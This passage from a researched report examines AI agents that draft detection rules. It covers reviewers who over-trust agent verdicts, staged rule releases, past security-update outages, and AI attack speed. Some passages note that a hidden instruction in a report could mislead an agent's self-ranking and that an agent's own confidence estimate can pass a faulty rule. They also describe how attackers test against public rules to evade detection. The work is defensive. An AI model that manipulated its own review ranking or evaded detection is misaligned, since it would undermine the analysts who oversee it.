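| Harmless, agent was right | 86% got it right | 65% got it right |
| Malicious, agent was right | 88% got it right | 82% got it right |

The ratio in the top row is 2.7, which Antipov rounds to three. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the ratio compares about 26 of 56 people with 9 of 52, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

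Bono concludes that analysts did not simply accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them, because the difference in the second row is small and could be due to chance. But the groups were too small to give much confidence in that conclusion. A 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 13 points in one direction to 25 in the other, so the agent's false alarms may have misled analysts quite often.

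The analysts also had good reason to agree with the agent, because Bono had told them, accurately, that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Seeing the verdicts did make people much better at recognising harmless emails. But the reason for having a person review the verdicts was to catch the other 5%, where the agent had cleared a malicious email.

Microsoft's product closes emails that the agent judges harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono takes the results as support for this, since people mostly agree with those verdicts anyway. But analysts in the control group, who saw no verdict, caught 83% of the emails that the agent would have wrongly cleared, which suggests that people are a good check on the agent only if they review emails without seeing its verdict. The control group also flagged about a third of harmless emails, so independent review creates extra work.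 Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, although he did publish the unfavourable number.

Reports from working SOCs are more reassuring. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a SOC where an AI assistant drafted verdicts on tickets for analysts to accept or change. The assistant and the analysts reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets. Each time, the assistant had drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign.

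The assistant was clearly wrong in only one of the seven disagreements. A computer had contacted a harmless service that reports a visitor's internet address. Some password-stealing malware also contacts such services, and the alert linked to a page about one such program as background. The assistant reported that program as if it were on the computer, and the analyst noticed the mistake. But all seven disagreements were about false alarms, where Bono also found little sign of over-reliance. Counting disagreements cannot reveal an attack that both the assistant and the analyst mistook for harmless activity.

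AI help makes analysts faster on average. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025), analysts using a commercial tool finished simulated investigations 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a randomised trial with a smaller gain of 22–26%. In that trial, experts, who tend to be the people reviewing rules, were about 26% slower with AI help on one response task.

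No published trial seems to have tested people who review detection rules. A note that a draft passed its tests and matched nothing in 30 days is a reassuring verdict, like "not malicious", so it is prudent to expect a similar effect.

### A queue of 60 drafts

Suppose an agent produces 60 drafts a day, which at AutoSigma's rate takes fewer than three reports. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them takes 20 hours, or the full working day of two and a half people. A team with one full-time reviewer can properly review 24 drafts a day, so the backlog grows by 36 a day. After ten working days, 360 drafts are waiting, which would take that reviewer another 15 days to read. If the reviewer tries to keep up instead, each draft gets eight minutes. A reviewer with only two hours a day would have two minutes per draft and would end up approving drafts without properly checking them.

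Grouping the drafts by source report saves review time. If half of the 20 minutes per draft is spent reading the source, and the 60 drafts come from three reports, the reviewer needs about ten and a half hours instead of 20, which is still more than a working day.

Drafts also have to be good enough to be worth reading. Suppose that whenever a reviewer rejects a draft, somebody writes the rule from scratch. Drafting then saves time only if

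```
review time < share of drafts accepted × time to write a rule by hand
```

If reviewing each draft rule takes 20 minutes and reviewers accept 37.5% of drafts, as Di Filippo and colleagues' panel did, each accepted rule takes about 53 minutes of review. The agent therefore saves time only on rules that would take a person longer than that to write. Better models should reduce the review time per accepted rule.

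The remaining option is to review some drafts more carefully than others. The ranking should depend on the worst damage a draft could plausibly do, and the agent's confidence should play no part in it, because a confident mistake is what the reviewer is there to find. A rule that blocks firewall restores scheduled with `at` belongs near the top even if it matched nothing in the back-test. Here is one way to divide the 60 drafts, with invented numbers:

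| What the draft does | Drafts | Review | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks something, or narrows or removes an existing rule | 3 | 30 minutes each | 90 minutes |
| Raises alerts | 22 | 5 minutes each | 110 minutes |
| Serves only as a hunting query | 15 | Two at random, 20 minutes each | 40 minutes |
| Failed a test or repeats an existing rule | 20 | None | None |

This comes to four hours. Drafts that narrow an existing rule are in the top group because the damage is invisible. An ordinary program should sort the drafts by reading each rule's action and comparing the rule with the existing ones. If the agent sorted its own drafts, one misunderstanding, or one hidden instruction in a report, could cause a dangerous rule to be reviewed last.

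Using a model to rank the queue is also risky because its ranking can be worse than a random one. *CT0* (2026) tested a security language model on 1.59 million alerts, assuming that analysts could review a quarter of them. The model's ranking kept 6.0% of the alert groups that belonged to labelled events. Choosing at random would have kept about 25%, and sorting by the number of alerts kept 42.4%. The model was given only message types and rough counts, and one with more information could do much better. But without the comparison, nobody would have known how bad the ranking was.

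The random checks serve that purpose here. If a reviewer reads 60 randomly chosen low-priority drafts and finds no serious fault, the rule of three puts the share of seriously faulty ones below about 5%. At two drafts per working day, that takes six weeks.

A team can also measure its reviewers the way Bono measured analysts, by occasionally planting a faulty draft and counting how many reviewers approve it. The planted drafts must not be able to reach the live system.

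### What the reviewer needs to see

Five minutes is enough for a useful check only if the evidence is already on the page:

- The converted query that the SIEM will run, and any difference from an existing rule.
- The origin of each condition: a sentence in the report, a public database, a template or the agent's own guess.
- The log records from the replayed attack, as the test machine wrote them.
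- The back-test period, the number of matches and a sample of them, with the machines and accounts involved.
- Each exclusion, and whether an intruder could satisfy it by renaming a file.
- What happens when the rule matches, on how many machines, and how to undo it.
- Anything the agent could not check, such as logs that 40 of the servers do not send.

Records of planned changes also help. Antipov notes that when a new service appears on ten servers at once, an investigator needs to compare it with an approved request, which won't exist yet if the company installs software before reporting it.

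Given the results of Bono's trial, the reviewer should see the report's claim and the sample matches first, note whether the activity looks malicious, and only then open the agent's assessment. This takes a little longer, so it makes most sense for the top-ranked drafts.

### The case for removing approval

Some people in the industry would rather drop the approval step. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) argues that it is time to take AI "off the leash" so that defenders can find and fix threats at machine speed. Aqsa Taylor of the security company Exaforce says in a sponsored Help Net Security article, *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* (2026), that customers' trust has grown faster than expected, but still counts human oversight among the conditions for safe autonomy. Microsoft has moved partly in this direction with an autonomous agent that looks for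 attacks missed by existing alerts. The agent has run in tens of thousands of customer networks since February 2026, according to Security Point Break's *Microsoft Reveals Production Metrics for Defender's AI Hunter* (2026).

This side has a real argument, because a rule for a campaign that is spreading today is of little use if it waits 15 days in the queue behind other drafts. Ranking drafts by possible harm makes the wait worse for urgent alert-only rules, which are low on the list. Supporters can also point out that a rushed approval delays a rule without making it safer, and lets everyone assume that somebody else checked it.

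Rules are usually late because of the backlog, which a team can shorten by asking the agent for fewer drafts. The 20 minutes of review seldom cause the delay, and they are far shorter than the seven-day silent run that Fortuna recommends for new rules.

A fast verdict can also be wrong. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the 2023 breach of 3CX, a business phone program, to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts. Attackers hid malware in the program's official version, so a quick check would have found a known maker and a valid signature.

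Tests of models that replace the human check give mixed results. AIDA missed few attacks in its own test, but in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model that closed about 90% of false alarms also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which it was shown an attack. The share of attacks that still reached analysts fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%. In a 2026 SANS survey of 536 professionals, summarised in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, well above the previous year's share.

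Antipov takes a middle position and would let an AI investigate on its own within limits that people set in advance, but with tighter limits on its rights to block systems, cut off employees and close investigations. Applied to rules, this would let an urgent alert-only rule go live as soon as it passes its tests, with a person reading it the next morning. The worst outcome is probably a night of false alerts. An urgent blocking rule would trigger a page to whoever is on call, who would have to review one draft instead of 60.

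## Releasing rules in stages, and failures where that was skipped

The person on call can approve an urgent blocking rule without putting it on every computer at once. In a staged release, the team first only records what a rule matches, then lets it alert people, and finally lets it block activity, starting with a few machines. The rule has to meet a set threshold at each stage before it moves to the next. Several large security companies have skipped these stages and published accounts of the resulting failures, which the stages can prevent.

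### Five stages and their numbers

These numbers suit the company from earlier sections, which has 1,000 rules and can handle about one false alert per rule every four days.

| Stage | What happens on a match | What permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The SIEM stores the match and alerts nobody | 12 days without a harmless match, or 19 days with one |
| Alert a few people | The rule's owner and two analysts get the alert | Over 14 days, they close the average alert within ten minutes |
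| Alert everyone | The alert joins the SOC's queue | 90 days without a harmless match |
| Block on a few machines | 300 machines block the activity, the rest raise alerts | Seven days without a wrong block or a technical fault |
| Block everywhere | Every machine blocks the activity | The owner renews the rule each year |

A rule that runs for 12 days without a false alert probably stays within its false-alert budget. If there is one false alert, the trial can continue, but the highest plausible daily rate is then about 4.7 divided by the number of days, rather than 3 divided by it, so the team needs 19 days for the same confidence. Days from the back-test count toward the total if nobody has changed the rule since. The silent run should still last at least a week, because it also tests the rule on live logs, which can arrive late.

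If a rule raises no alerts during the stage when only a few people receive its alerts, the team can replay the attack and check whether an analyst who did not write the rule understands the resulting alert.

Most rules should stop at alerting everyone rather than go on to blocking. To show that a rule is right at least 90% of the time, it would have to catch about 30 real attacks in a row without a false match, and few rules ever catch that many. The rate of harmless matches is easier to measure. After 90 days without one, the rule would probably block something legitimate no more than once a month. That may be acceptable if a wrong block locks out one employee for half a day, but not if it stops the ordering system.

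The trial on a few machines is mainly for finding technical faults, such as crashes. If a fault breaks one machine in 100, a trial on 100 machines has a 37% chance of missing it, and a trial on 300 has a 5% chance. The group should include every kind of machine, since a trial on 300 laptops won't find a fault that only affects database servers.

At every stage, the SIEM should automatically withdraw a rule when its daily matches reach a limit. A rule that averages one match every four days will match three or more times in one day about once in 460 days. With 1,000 such rules, a limit of three would withdraw about two rules a day, and a limit of four about one a week. Real matches come in clusters, so more rules would be withdrawn than these figures suggest.

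A burst of matches can also be a real attack. If the limit silenced the rule, an intruder could disable it by deliberately triggering it a few times. An alert-only rule that exceeds its limit should therefore combine further matches into one alert and notify its owner. A blocking rule is harder to handle, because one that stops malware on 500 machines in ten minutes may be working correctly. The safer default is usually to switch the rule back to alerting and page somebody who can decide within minutes.

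The owner has to be a named person. They receive these notices and either renew the rule or let it lapse on its expiry date. A rule for a file hash might expire after 30 days and a behaviour rule after a year. Renewal should include replaying the attack, because a rule that has stopped working raises no alerts. Renewing 1,000 rules every year means handling about four each working day.

### Four releases that went wrong

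CrowdStrike's security software runs on customers' computers and receives new detection rules as small data files. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out two new rules for attacks on a channel that Windows programs use to exchange data. One of them crashed the computers that loaded it. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million Windows machines (*Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, 2024).

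CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 values on which rules of this type could set conditions and the 20 that the software supplied. Nobody had noticed because every earlier rule accepted anything as the 21st value. One of the new rules set a condition on that value, so the software tried to read a value that did not exist. Because the software runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

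A program had checked the new rules before release, but it also assumed 21 values, and no test had used a specific condition in the last field. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company relied on this program, a stress test from March and the success of earlier rules. The company released updates to the software itself in stages, starting with its own staff, but did not do this for rules. It has since added staged releases for rules, with a waiting period between groups of machines. Even a first group of 1% would have meant about 85,000 crashed computers, so the first group needs to be much smaller.

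Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors and filter out attacks. On 2 July 2019, a new firewall rule used up the processors on all the servers that handled web traffic, and traffic fell by about 80% during the 27-minute outage. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, blames a regular expression that included the equivalent of `.*.*=.*`, where each `.*` matches any text. The matching program tried many ways of dividing the text between the first two `.*`s. Matching `x=x` takes 23 steps, and with 20 letters after the equals sign it takes 555.

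The rule was in a "simulate" mode that counts matches without blocking them, but the servers still had to run it. A colleague had approved the change, and the tests had sent a large collection of harmful and harmless requests through the firewall, but no test measured processor use. Weeks earlier, engineers had accidentally removed a safeguard against regular expressions that use too much processor time. Cloudflare released its ordinary software first to a site that only employees use and then to small groups of customers, but it sent firewall rules everywhere within seconds so that it could respond quickly to new attacks.

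Switching the firewall off also took longer than it should have. Staff could not log in to their own control panel, because it depended on the network that had failed. A team's way of withdrawing a rule should not depend on anything the rule can break.

On 13 January 2023, an update to Microsoft Defender caused an existing rule to match harmless files and delete them, mostly the shortcuts that people use to start programs. The rule was meant to stop macros (small programs inside Office documents) from calling Windows functions. Woodgate (2023), in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, reports that customers who had the rule in audit mode, which only records matches, lost nothing. The corrected update did not restore the shortcuts, and ten days later Microsoft was still improving a script that recreated many of them.

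Woodgate does not say how many machines were affected or why Microsoft's checks missed the fault. Nearly every Windows computer has shortcuts, so a trial on a few hundred ordinary machines would very probably have exposed it. Testing the rule in audit mode before switching to blocking did not protect customers, because the update changed what the rule matched while it was already blocking. A rule should return to the recording stage whenever its logic changes.

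In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software identified `svchost.exe`, a file that Windows needs to run, as a virus. Computers with one version of Windows XP quarantined the file, restarted repeatedly, and lost their network connections. McAfee said a recent change to its test environment had let the faulty update out (AFP, 2010, *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls*). According to *Follow-up* (Jason, 2010), a McAfee engineer told customers that a colleague had altered the test environment to match a government customer's computers and had not changed it back, so the tests did not expose the fault on the affected version of Windows.

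McAfee put the damage at less than half of one percent of its customers. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* gives the company's total as 60 million business users, so up to 300,000 machines could have been affected, which matches the highest outside guess. At an estimated 30 minutes of manual work each, repairs could have taken 150,000 hours. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explains that companies could not use McAfee's central update tool to undo the change because the broken machines were offline.

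One organisation told the SANS Internet Storm Center that it had escaped because it sends each update to a small pilot group first. Jason reports that McAfee advised either doing this or delaying updates, and asks what happens if everybody delays. Delaying only works if somebody else installs the update first, so the company that writes the rules is in the best position to stage them.

### What these failures imply for agents

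As far as the companies' accounts show, people and conventional software caused these failures. CrowdStrike says the rules in its faulty file are separate from its AI models. The four cases are therefore not evidence that agents write more dangerous rules than people do.

They do show that review and testing miss some faults, even at companies that release rules constantly. These missed faults matter more as the number of releases grows. Suppose one release in 10,000 causes an outage. Cloudflare's firewall team made about eight changes a day in 2019, which would cause one outage every three and a half years. An agent releasing 60 rules a day, each as safe as the human ones, would cause one about every five and a half months.

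Reading the rule more carefully would not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage either, because the rule followed the format's definition and the software that read it was faulty. Agents that write more varied rules than people do may more often be the first to use an untested feature.

Most of the agent-written rules in the research run in a SIEM, on copies of logs. A bad one can slow the SIEM or flood the SOC with alerts, but it cannot crash a laptop unless someone connects it to an automatic response. The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare rules ran inside the systems they were watching, so they did damage even though neither was blocking anything. A rule like that needs to go to a small group of machines first, even when it only records matches.

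Releasing in stages need not delay an urgent rule by much. Cloudflare's monitoring raised its first alarm three minutes after the release, and CrowdStrike's rule crashed each computer the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity. Running each rule on a small group of machines for fifteen minutes first would probably have exposed both faults.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

A limited search found no documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI-written detection rule caused an outage or other harm. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies rarely disclose whether AI wrote a rule, and a rule that misses an attack produces no visible failure to report.

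Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, while its engineers were protecting customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building web pages. They released the first change gradually. According to Cyber Daily, they then disabled an internal tool for testing the firewall, and that change went everywhere at once and triggered an old fault. Cloudflare (2025) reported that 28% of the applications behind its network failed for about 25 minutes. After the 2019 outage, the company had planned to release firewall rules in stages, but it sent this change by a route that had no stages.

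In November 2026, a series of outages disrupted Microsoft 365 email, Chase bank and Apple's iCloud, and American air traffic controllers halted flights. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that bank executives and the US National Security Agency privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI were to blame. Government officials say the outages are not connected. The head of the security company Sophos also thinks that hurried preparation for AI attacks caused more of the disruption than attacks did, according to an interview in *Sophos CEO On Why The Push To Prevent AI Attacks* (Alspach, 2026).

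These were software fixes and upgrades rather than detection rules, but rule writers also have a strong incentive to shorten trials when they have many more changes to make. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier.

### How rules change after release

Rules that cause no outage still need work. Long and Evans counted 8,234 changes to the detection logic of 4,204 Sigma rules, or about two per rule. They had GPT-5 judge the purpose of each change by comparing the rule's text before and after. It classed 41% as widening what the rule catches and 30% as cutting false positives, with the rest mixed or unclear. They checked these labels for consistency but did not ask the rules' authors.

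The median gap between two consecutive changes that cut a rule's false positives was 32 days, compared with 125 days between two that widened a rule. Long and Evans suggest that people fix noisy rules quickly but widen coverage only after learning of a new threat.

Some rules' histories show why they keep changing. A Sigma rule for Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, gained about 180 conditions in December 2021. Two weeks later, about 150 conditions were removed because the long list was slowing searches down. Splunk's rule for new administrator accounts has repeatedly switched between accepting either of two events and requiring both. Long and Evans suggest splitting it into two rules with separate alert queues, which seems sensible because it would suit both teams that want few alerts and teams that want to miss nothing.

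Edits can also break a rule. In a Splunk rule about access keys for Amazon's cloud, one edit reversed the meaning of a condition, and another added a stray word that every matching record then had to contain. Later edits corrected both. An edit to a Sigma rule about changes to Microsoft Defender's settings switched it to a different log, and successive versions then spelled the same field three ways. Whether such edits help depends on which logs an organisation collects, which neither a person nor an agent can determine from the rule's text.

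### An agent that keeps editing

If an agent adds 20 rules a day and its rules need as much upkeep as Sigma's, the team will eventually need to make about 40 changes a day to the logic of existing rules. At 20 minutes each, reviewing those changes would take more than 13 hours a day, on top of reviewing the new rules. The agent can draft the changes too, but each one should go through the release stages again.

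Whether an agent's edits narrow or widen its rules depends on what the agent responds to. An agent that acts on analysts' complaints, which are mostly about false alarms, will keep narrowing its rules. If each edit loses only 2% of the attacks a rule still catches, no single edit would look like a mistake, but after 30 edits the rule would have about 55% of its original coverage. An agent with the goal of covering more ATT&CK techniques would keep widening its rules until the SOC could not keep up with the alerts.

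Two agents with these goals could undo each other's work. In Sigma, authors who had widened a rule took a median of 44 days to cut its false positives. Agents could reverse each other's changes several times a day, in which case no version would last long enough to finish the 12 days of silent recording.

A team can limit this drift by testing every new version on the same recorded attacks as the first version, instead of only comparing it with the previous one. The recordings should be stored where the agent can't change them. The team can also cap the number of edits per rule each month and have a person decide what to do with any rule that reaches the cap, since a rule that needs constant repair may be written to detect the wrong trace.

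### Exceptions that hide attacks

Authors often reduce a rule's false alarms by adding an exception. Splunk has a rule that detects intruders starting PowerShell on another computer. It went unchanged for two and a half years, until its authors excluded commands that mention `C:\Windows\CCM\`, the folder of a Microsoft program for distributing software. The exception checks only the command's text, so an intruder could evade the rule by mentioning that folder anywhere in the command.

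Some detection rules need more exceptions as they grow. One Sigma rule compares the name stored inside a Windows program with its name on disk to find programs that intruders have renamed to disguise them. Each program added to the rule's list therefore also needs an exception for its legitimate name. Long and Evans found that six of the seven changes they could classify widened and narrowed the rule at once. The exceptions are part of the design, and an agent that removed them to tidy the rule would cause a flood of alerts.

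An exception for noise should be as narrow as the activity it excuses. For the nightly backup that sets off the `at` rule, ignoring any command that contains `backup.sh` would be careless. This version is better:

```yaml
    filter_backup:
        CommandLine: 'sh -c echo /opt/backup/run.sh | at 02:00'
        User: 'backup'
    condition: all of selection_* and not filter_backup
```

An intruder would need control of the backup account, and could then only schedule the same script at the same time without raising an alert. The remaining risk is that the intruder changes the script, so only administrators should be able to edit it. The SIEM can also keep recording the excluded matches without raising alerts, so investigators can search them if they later suspect the account.

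Intruders use exceptions in other security products too. The Sigma rule with the three spellings looks for additions to Defender's exclusion list, which sets what the antivirus program ignores. A team should similarly alert a person whenever anyone, including an agent, adds an exception to its own rules.

Each exception also needs an owner and an expiry date. If the company has replaced its backup system by that date, the exception lapses without causing any alerts. If the job still runs, the rule raises one alert the next night, and the owner can renew the exception in a minute.

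## Whether automated defence keeps pace with automated attack

Agents can write and repair detection rules much faster than people can. Whether this lets defenders keep up with attackers who also use agents depends on how much of the delay in getting a rule live comes from writing it, and on how much an attacker can do in the meantime.

### Where the days go

Suppose a team writes a rule from a threat report. The numbers are invented:

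| Step | Without an agent | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The attack begins and somebody publishes a report | 10 days | 10 days |
| Drafting and testing | 3 days | Under an hour |
| Approval | 1 day | 1 day |
| Release | 1 day | Minutes |
| Total | 15 days | About 11 days |

The agent saves four days. The 10-day wait for the report remains, because somebody still has to notice the attack, investigate it and write about it. Dropping approval, as some people in the industry want, would save only one more day. If the team replaced the release day with the week of silent running that Fortuna recommends, the total would be 21 days without an agent and 18 with one.

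The value of those four days depends on how long the attackers keep using the same method. If they hit the same number of organisations every day, this is the share of victims they reach after the rule goes live:

| Length of the campaign | Rule live on day 15 | Rule live on day 11 | Rule live on day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 30 days | 50% | 63% | 80% |
| 90 days | 83% | 88% | 93% |

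The last column assumes both an agent and a report published five days sooner. In a month-long campaign, the earlier report helps slightly more than the agent. All of these results are worse if attacks are concentrated at the start. If the number of new victims halves every week, only 23% come after day 15 and 34% after day 11.

Rules written from reports therefore help most against attackers who repeat themselves. They cannot protect the first victim from the initial breach, but they can reveal an intruder who is still in its network. Mitra and colleagues (2026) cite a reported average of 181 days to identify a breach and another 60 to contain it. A victim that runs a new rule over its stored logs on day 15 might find the intruder five months sooner than that average, though this would be too late if the intruder needed only a day.

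### How fast attackers move

The best measurement of attacker speed comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated company network and, unlike earlier ones, has no weak route planted for models to find. Both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

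Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra won all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Twelve wins in 12 runs are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. GPT-6 Astra won all 11 of its runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. Even this slower model could finish several attacks in a row while a team waited 11 days for its rule.

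The test left out much of what slows a real intruder. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main limits. The network had automatic security controls but no security team to respond to the models. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would behave differently. AISI still regards the results as a minimum, because the models can probably do more than this one network required.

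The improvement has been very fast. AISI reported the first model to finish an easier simulated network, The Last Ones, only in April. That model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length had doubled every 4.7 months, a rate of nearly sixfold a year. Three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months.

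Attackers don't need the best model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that, in AISI's figures, one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download. These prices are per attempt, and a weaker model fails more often. On The Last Ones, open models were about seven months behind the best closed ones.

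There is less evidence from real attacks. Mitra and colleagues cite a figure of under 30 minutes for attackers to cross a network, but did not measure it. Jones (2026) writes in *Security after signatures*, an article for the security vendor Darktrace, that attackers often exploit a flaw before it has a CVE number. If so, these attacks start before the public notice that many reports and rules depend on.

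In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, at times making several requests a second. People still made a handful of important decisions in each attack, and Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. This was an early case with a weaker model than those available now, but attackers evidently also face review steps and model errors.

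Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen the clearest change. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that early in November 2026, officials had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws that AI was helping to find. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November the agency announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using software built for legitimate security tests, often with cheap open models, and all the weaknesses they exploited were already known. This is relatively good news for defenders, who can write rules for known methods without waiting for a report on the latest attack.

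MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) argues that defenders should stop trying to fight AI with AI. Its main example is WannaCry, a ransomware program that spread between networks on its own long before language models could hack anything, reaching an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. WannaCry shows that defenders have faced automated attacks before, but it is less helpful for understanding attacks by language models. It used the same exploit everywhere, so one good rule could recognise it on every network, whereas a model can choose a different route into each one.

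Faster rule writing also does not shorten the delay between an event and its alert, which can give a fast intruder time to spread. Splunk's `at` rule runs once an hour, so an alert arrives half an hour after the event on average. If an intruder needs 30 minutes to spread and an analyst needs ten to react, the analyst is in time about a third of the time. Running the rule every five minutes over the last ten minutes of records would remove most of the delay. At the invented prices used earlier, this would cost $20 a day instead of $10.

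### How fast defenders move

InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*, by Willem Berroubache, is the most detailed production account. It covers the central systems of a large phone company's 5G network. Berroubache manages security monitoring for those systems at the French operator Orange.

The system starts from the company's own telemetry instead of threat reports. A statistical filter scores all activity for how unusual it is and passes only the most unusual events to the language models. One agent decides whether the pattern is new, and another writes a rule for it with test examples. A reviewing agent then applies a fixed policy, written as code, that releases the rule, rejects it or passes it to a person. When this works, it removes the 10-day wait as well as the drafting time, because the system doesn't need a report.

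Berroubache reports that the average times to detect and respond to an incident both fell by about 40%. The agents wrote more than 80 rules that nobody would otherwise have written, and the human work on each rule fell from about three hours to 15 minutes.

The 40% is hard to interpret. It comes from an internal benchmark against the company's previous system, and the article gives no starting times, so it could mean a saving of four minutes or four days. The article also omits how many incidents the benchmark included and how many false alerts the 80 rules raise. CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026) describes what is very probably the same system. In June 2026 the system was still in active development, with a rollout under way, and faster detection was a stated goal. Both accounts could be true if the benchmark ran before the full rollout, but then the 40%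 would not describe normal operation.

The saving in work per rule is more believable, but its effect on delay depends on the backlog. For a team with no backlog, saving two hours and 45 minutes shortens a 15-day delay by less than 1%. For a team with too few engineers, most of the three days of drafting is spent waiting for somebody to be free. An engineer who does nothing else can finish fewer than three rules a day at three hours each, or 32 at 15 minutes each. Berroubache thinks writing capacity is the bottleneck in an experienced SOC, but warns that the engineers' work shifts to maintaining the policy and checking the agents.

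The policy's safety depends partly on the agents it is supposed to control. In the published example, it releases a rule only if the agent's confidence is at least 0.7 and the share of customer traffic at risk is below a limit. The agent that proposes the rule estimates both numbers. A confident mistake would therefore pass, unless it involved certain sensitive equipment, because the policy always sends those cases to a person.

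An example request in the article also allows a false positive rate of 0.5%. On the network with 50 million events a day, this would permit 250,000 false alerts a day if it applied to every event. The limit presumably applies to a small test set, in which case it is of little use for estimating the load on the SOC.

According to Berroubache, the measure that matters is the time from a new kind of attack appearing anywhere to the SOC having a live rule for it, which is the total in the timeline above. This is a better measure than any the article reports, but Berroubache gives no figure for it.

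Another way to remove the wait is to invent the attacks first. ZenML's *AI-powered autonomous threat analysis for cybersecurity at scale* describes a system at Amazon that began at an internal hackathon in August 2024 and is now in production. Some agents attack test infrastructure while others work to detect the attacks, so a rule for a method the agents think of can exist before any criminal uses it. Because they work on test infrastructure, the agents can also try things that would be reckless on a live network.

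### Attackers can test against the rules too

Sigma's rules are public, so attackers can read them and test their attacks against them. *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* tested its rules with Zircolite, a free program that checks exported Windows logs against Sigma rules without a SIEM. An attacker can carry out the planned attack on a spare computer, run Zircolite on the logs with the whole public collection of rules, and change whatever raises an alert. The attacker can repeat this a hundred times overnight without any defender seeing it.

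Models make each round less work. They can rewrite a command in seconds, and the `at` rule misses five simple variations of the same attack. Models already have some skill at avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes evasion among its 22 short tasks, and the model solved 20 of them at least once, although the others covered network attacks and software flaws.

Defenders are not helpless here, because an attacker has to avoid every rule at every step, and cannot test against rules that are private. The Last Ones takes 32 steps. If each step in an attack of that length has a 5% chance of matching a private rule, and the chances are independent, the attacker gets through without an alert about 19% of the time:

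```
0.95^32 ≈ 0.19
```

At 2% per step the figure is 52%. Real chances are not independent, since a company that collects no logs from a server will miss everything that happens there. An alert also only helps if somebody reads it in time. Still, the usual saying that attackers need only one weakness while defenders must protect everything applies only to getting in. Once inside, the attacker has to avoid detection many times in a row.

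AISI's tests do not measure whether automated defence keeps pace with automated attack. AISI wrote that its earlier simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for raising alerts, so the models had no reason to avoid detection. A model that had to avoid alerts might take longer or choose worse routes, or it might turn out to be good at hiding.

A company can keep some rules private, and agents reduce the work of writing rules that fit one network. Publishing a rule helps other defenders but also shows attackers what to avoid, so the best rules to publish are those that attackers would find hard to evade even after reading them. Elastic's rule for new `at` job files is harder to evade than any rule about the text of a command, because an attacker who rewrites the command still creates the file.

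### Rewriting rules automatically

ARMS, the system in the October 2026 paper on rule mutation, tries to anticipate attackers who switch methods. It looks for techniques related to the original rule's in three ways:

- Techniques under the same parent entry in ATT&CK, such as PowerShell and the ordinary Windows command prompt.
- Techniques with similar descriptions, judged by a model that turns text into vectors.
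- Techniques that need the same conditions, such as the same access rights, and serve the same tactic.

For each technique that applies to the company's systems, a model then rewrites the rule to fit the Atomic Red Team command closest to the original attack.

The researchers ran it on 50 rules from Sigma's public collection with three different models. A security practitioner and a model judge assessed whether each new rule kept the original purpose and had working logic:

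| | New rules | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| ARMS with Foundation-Sec | 173 | 95.9% |
| ARMS with Lily | 179 | 88.8% |
| ARMS with GPT-4o-mini | 168 | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o without ARMS | 93 | 54.8% |

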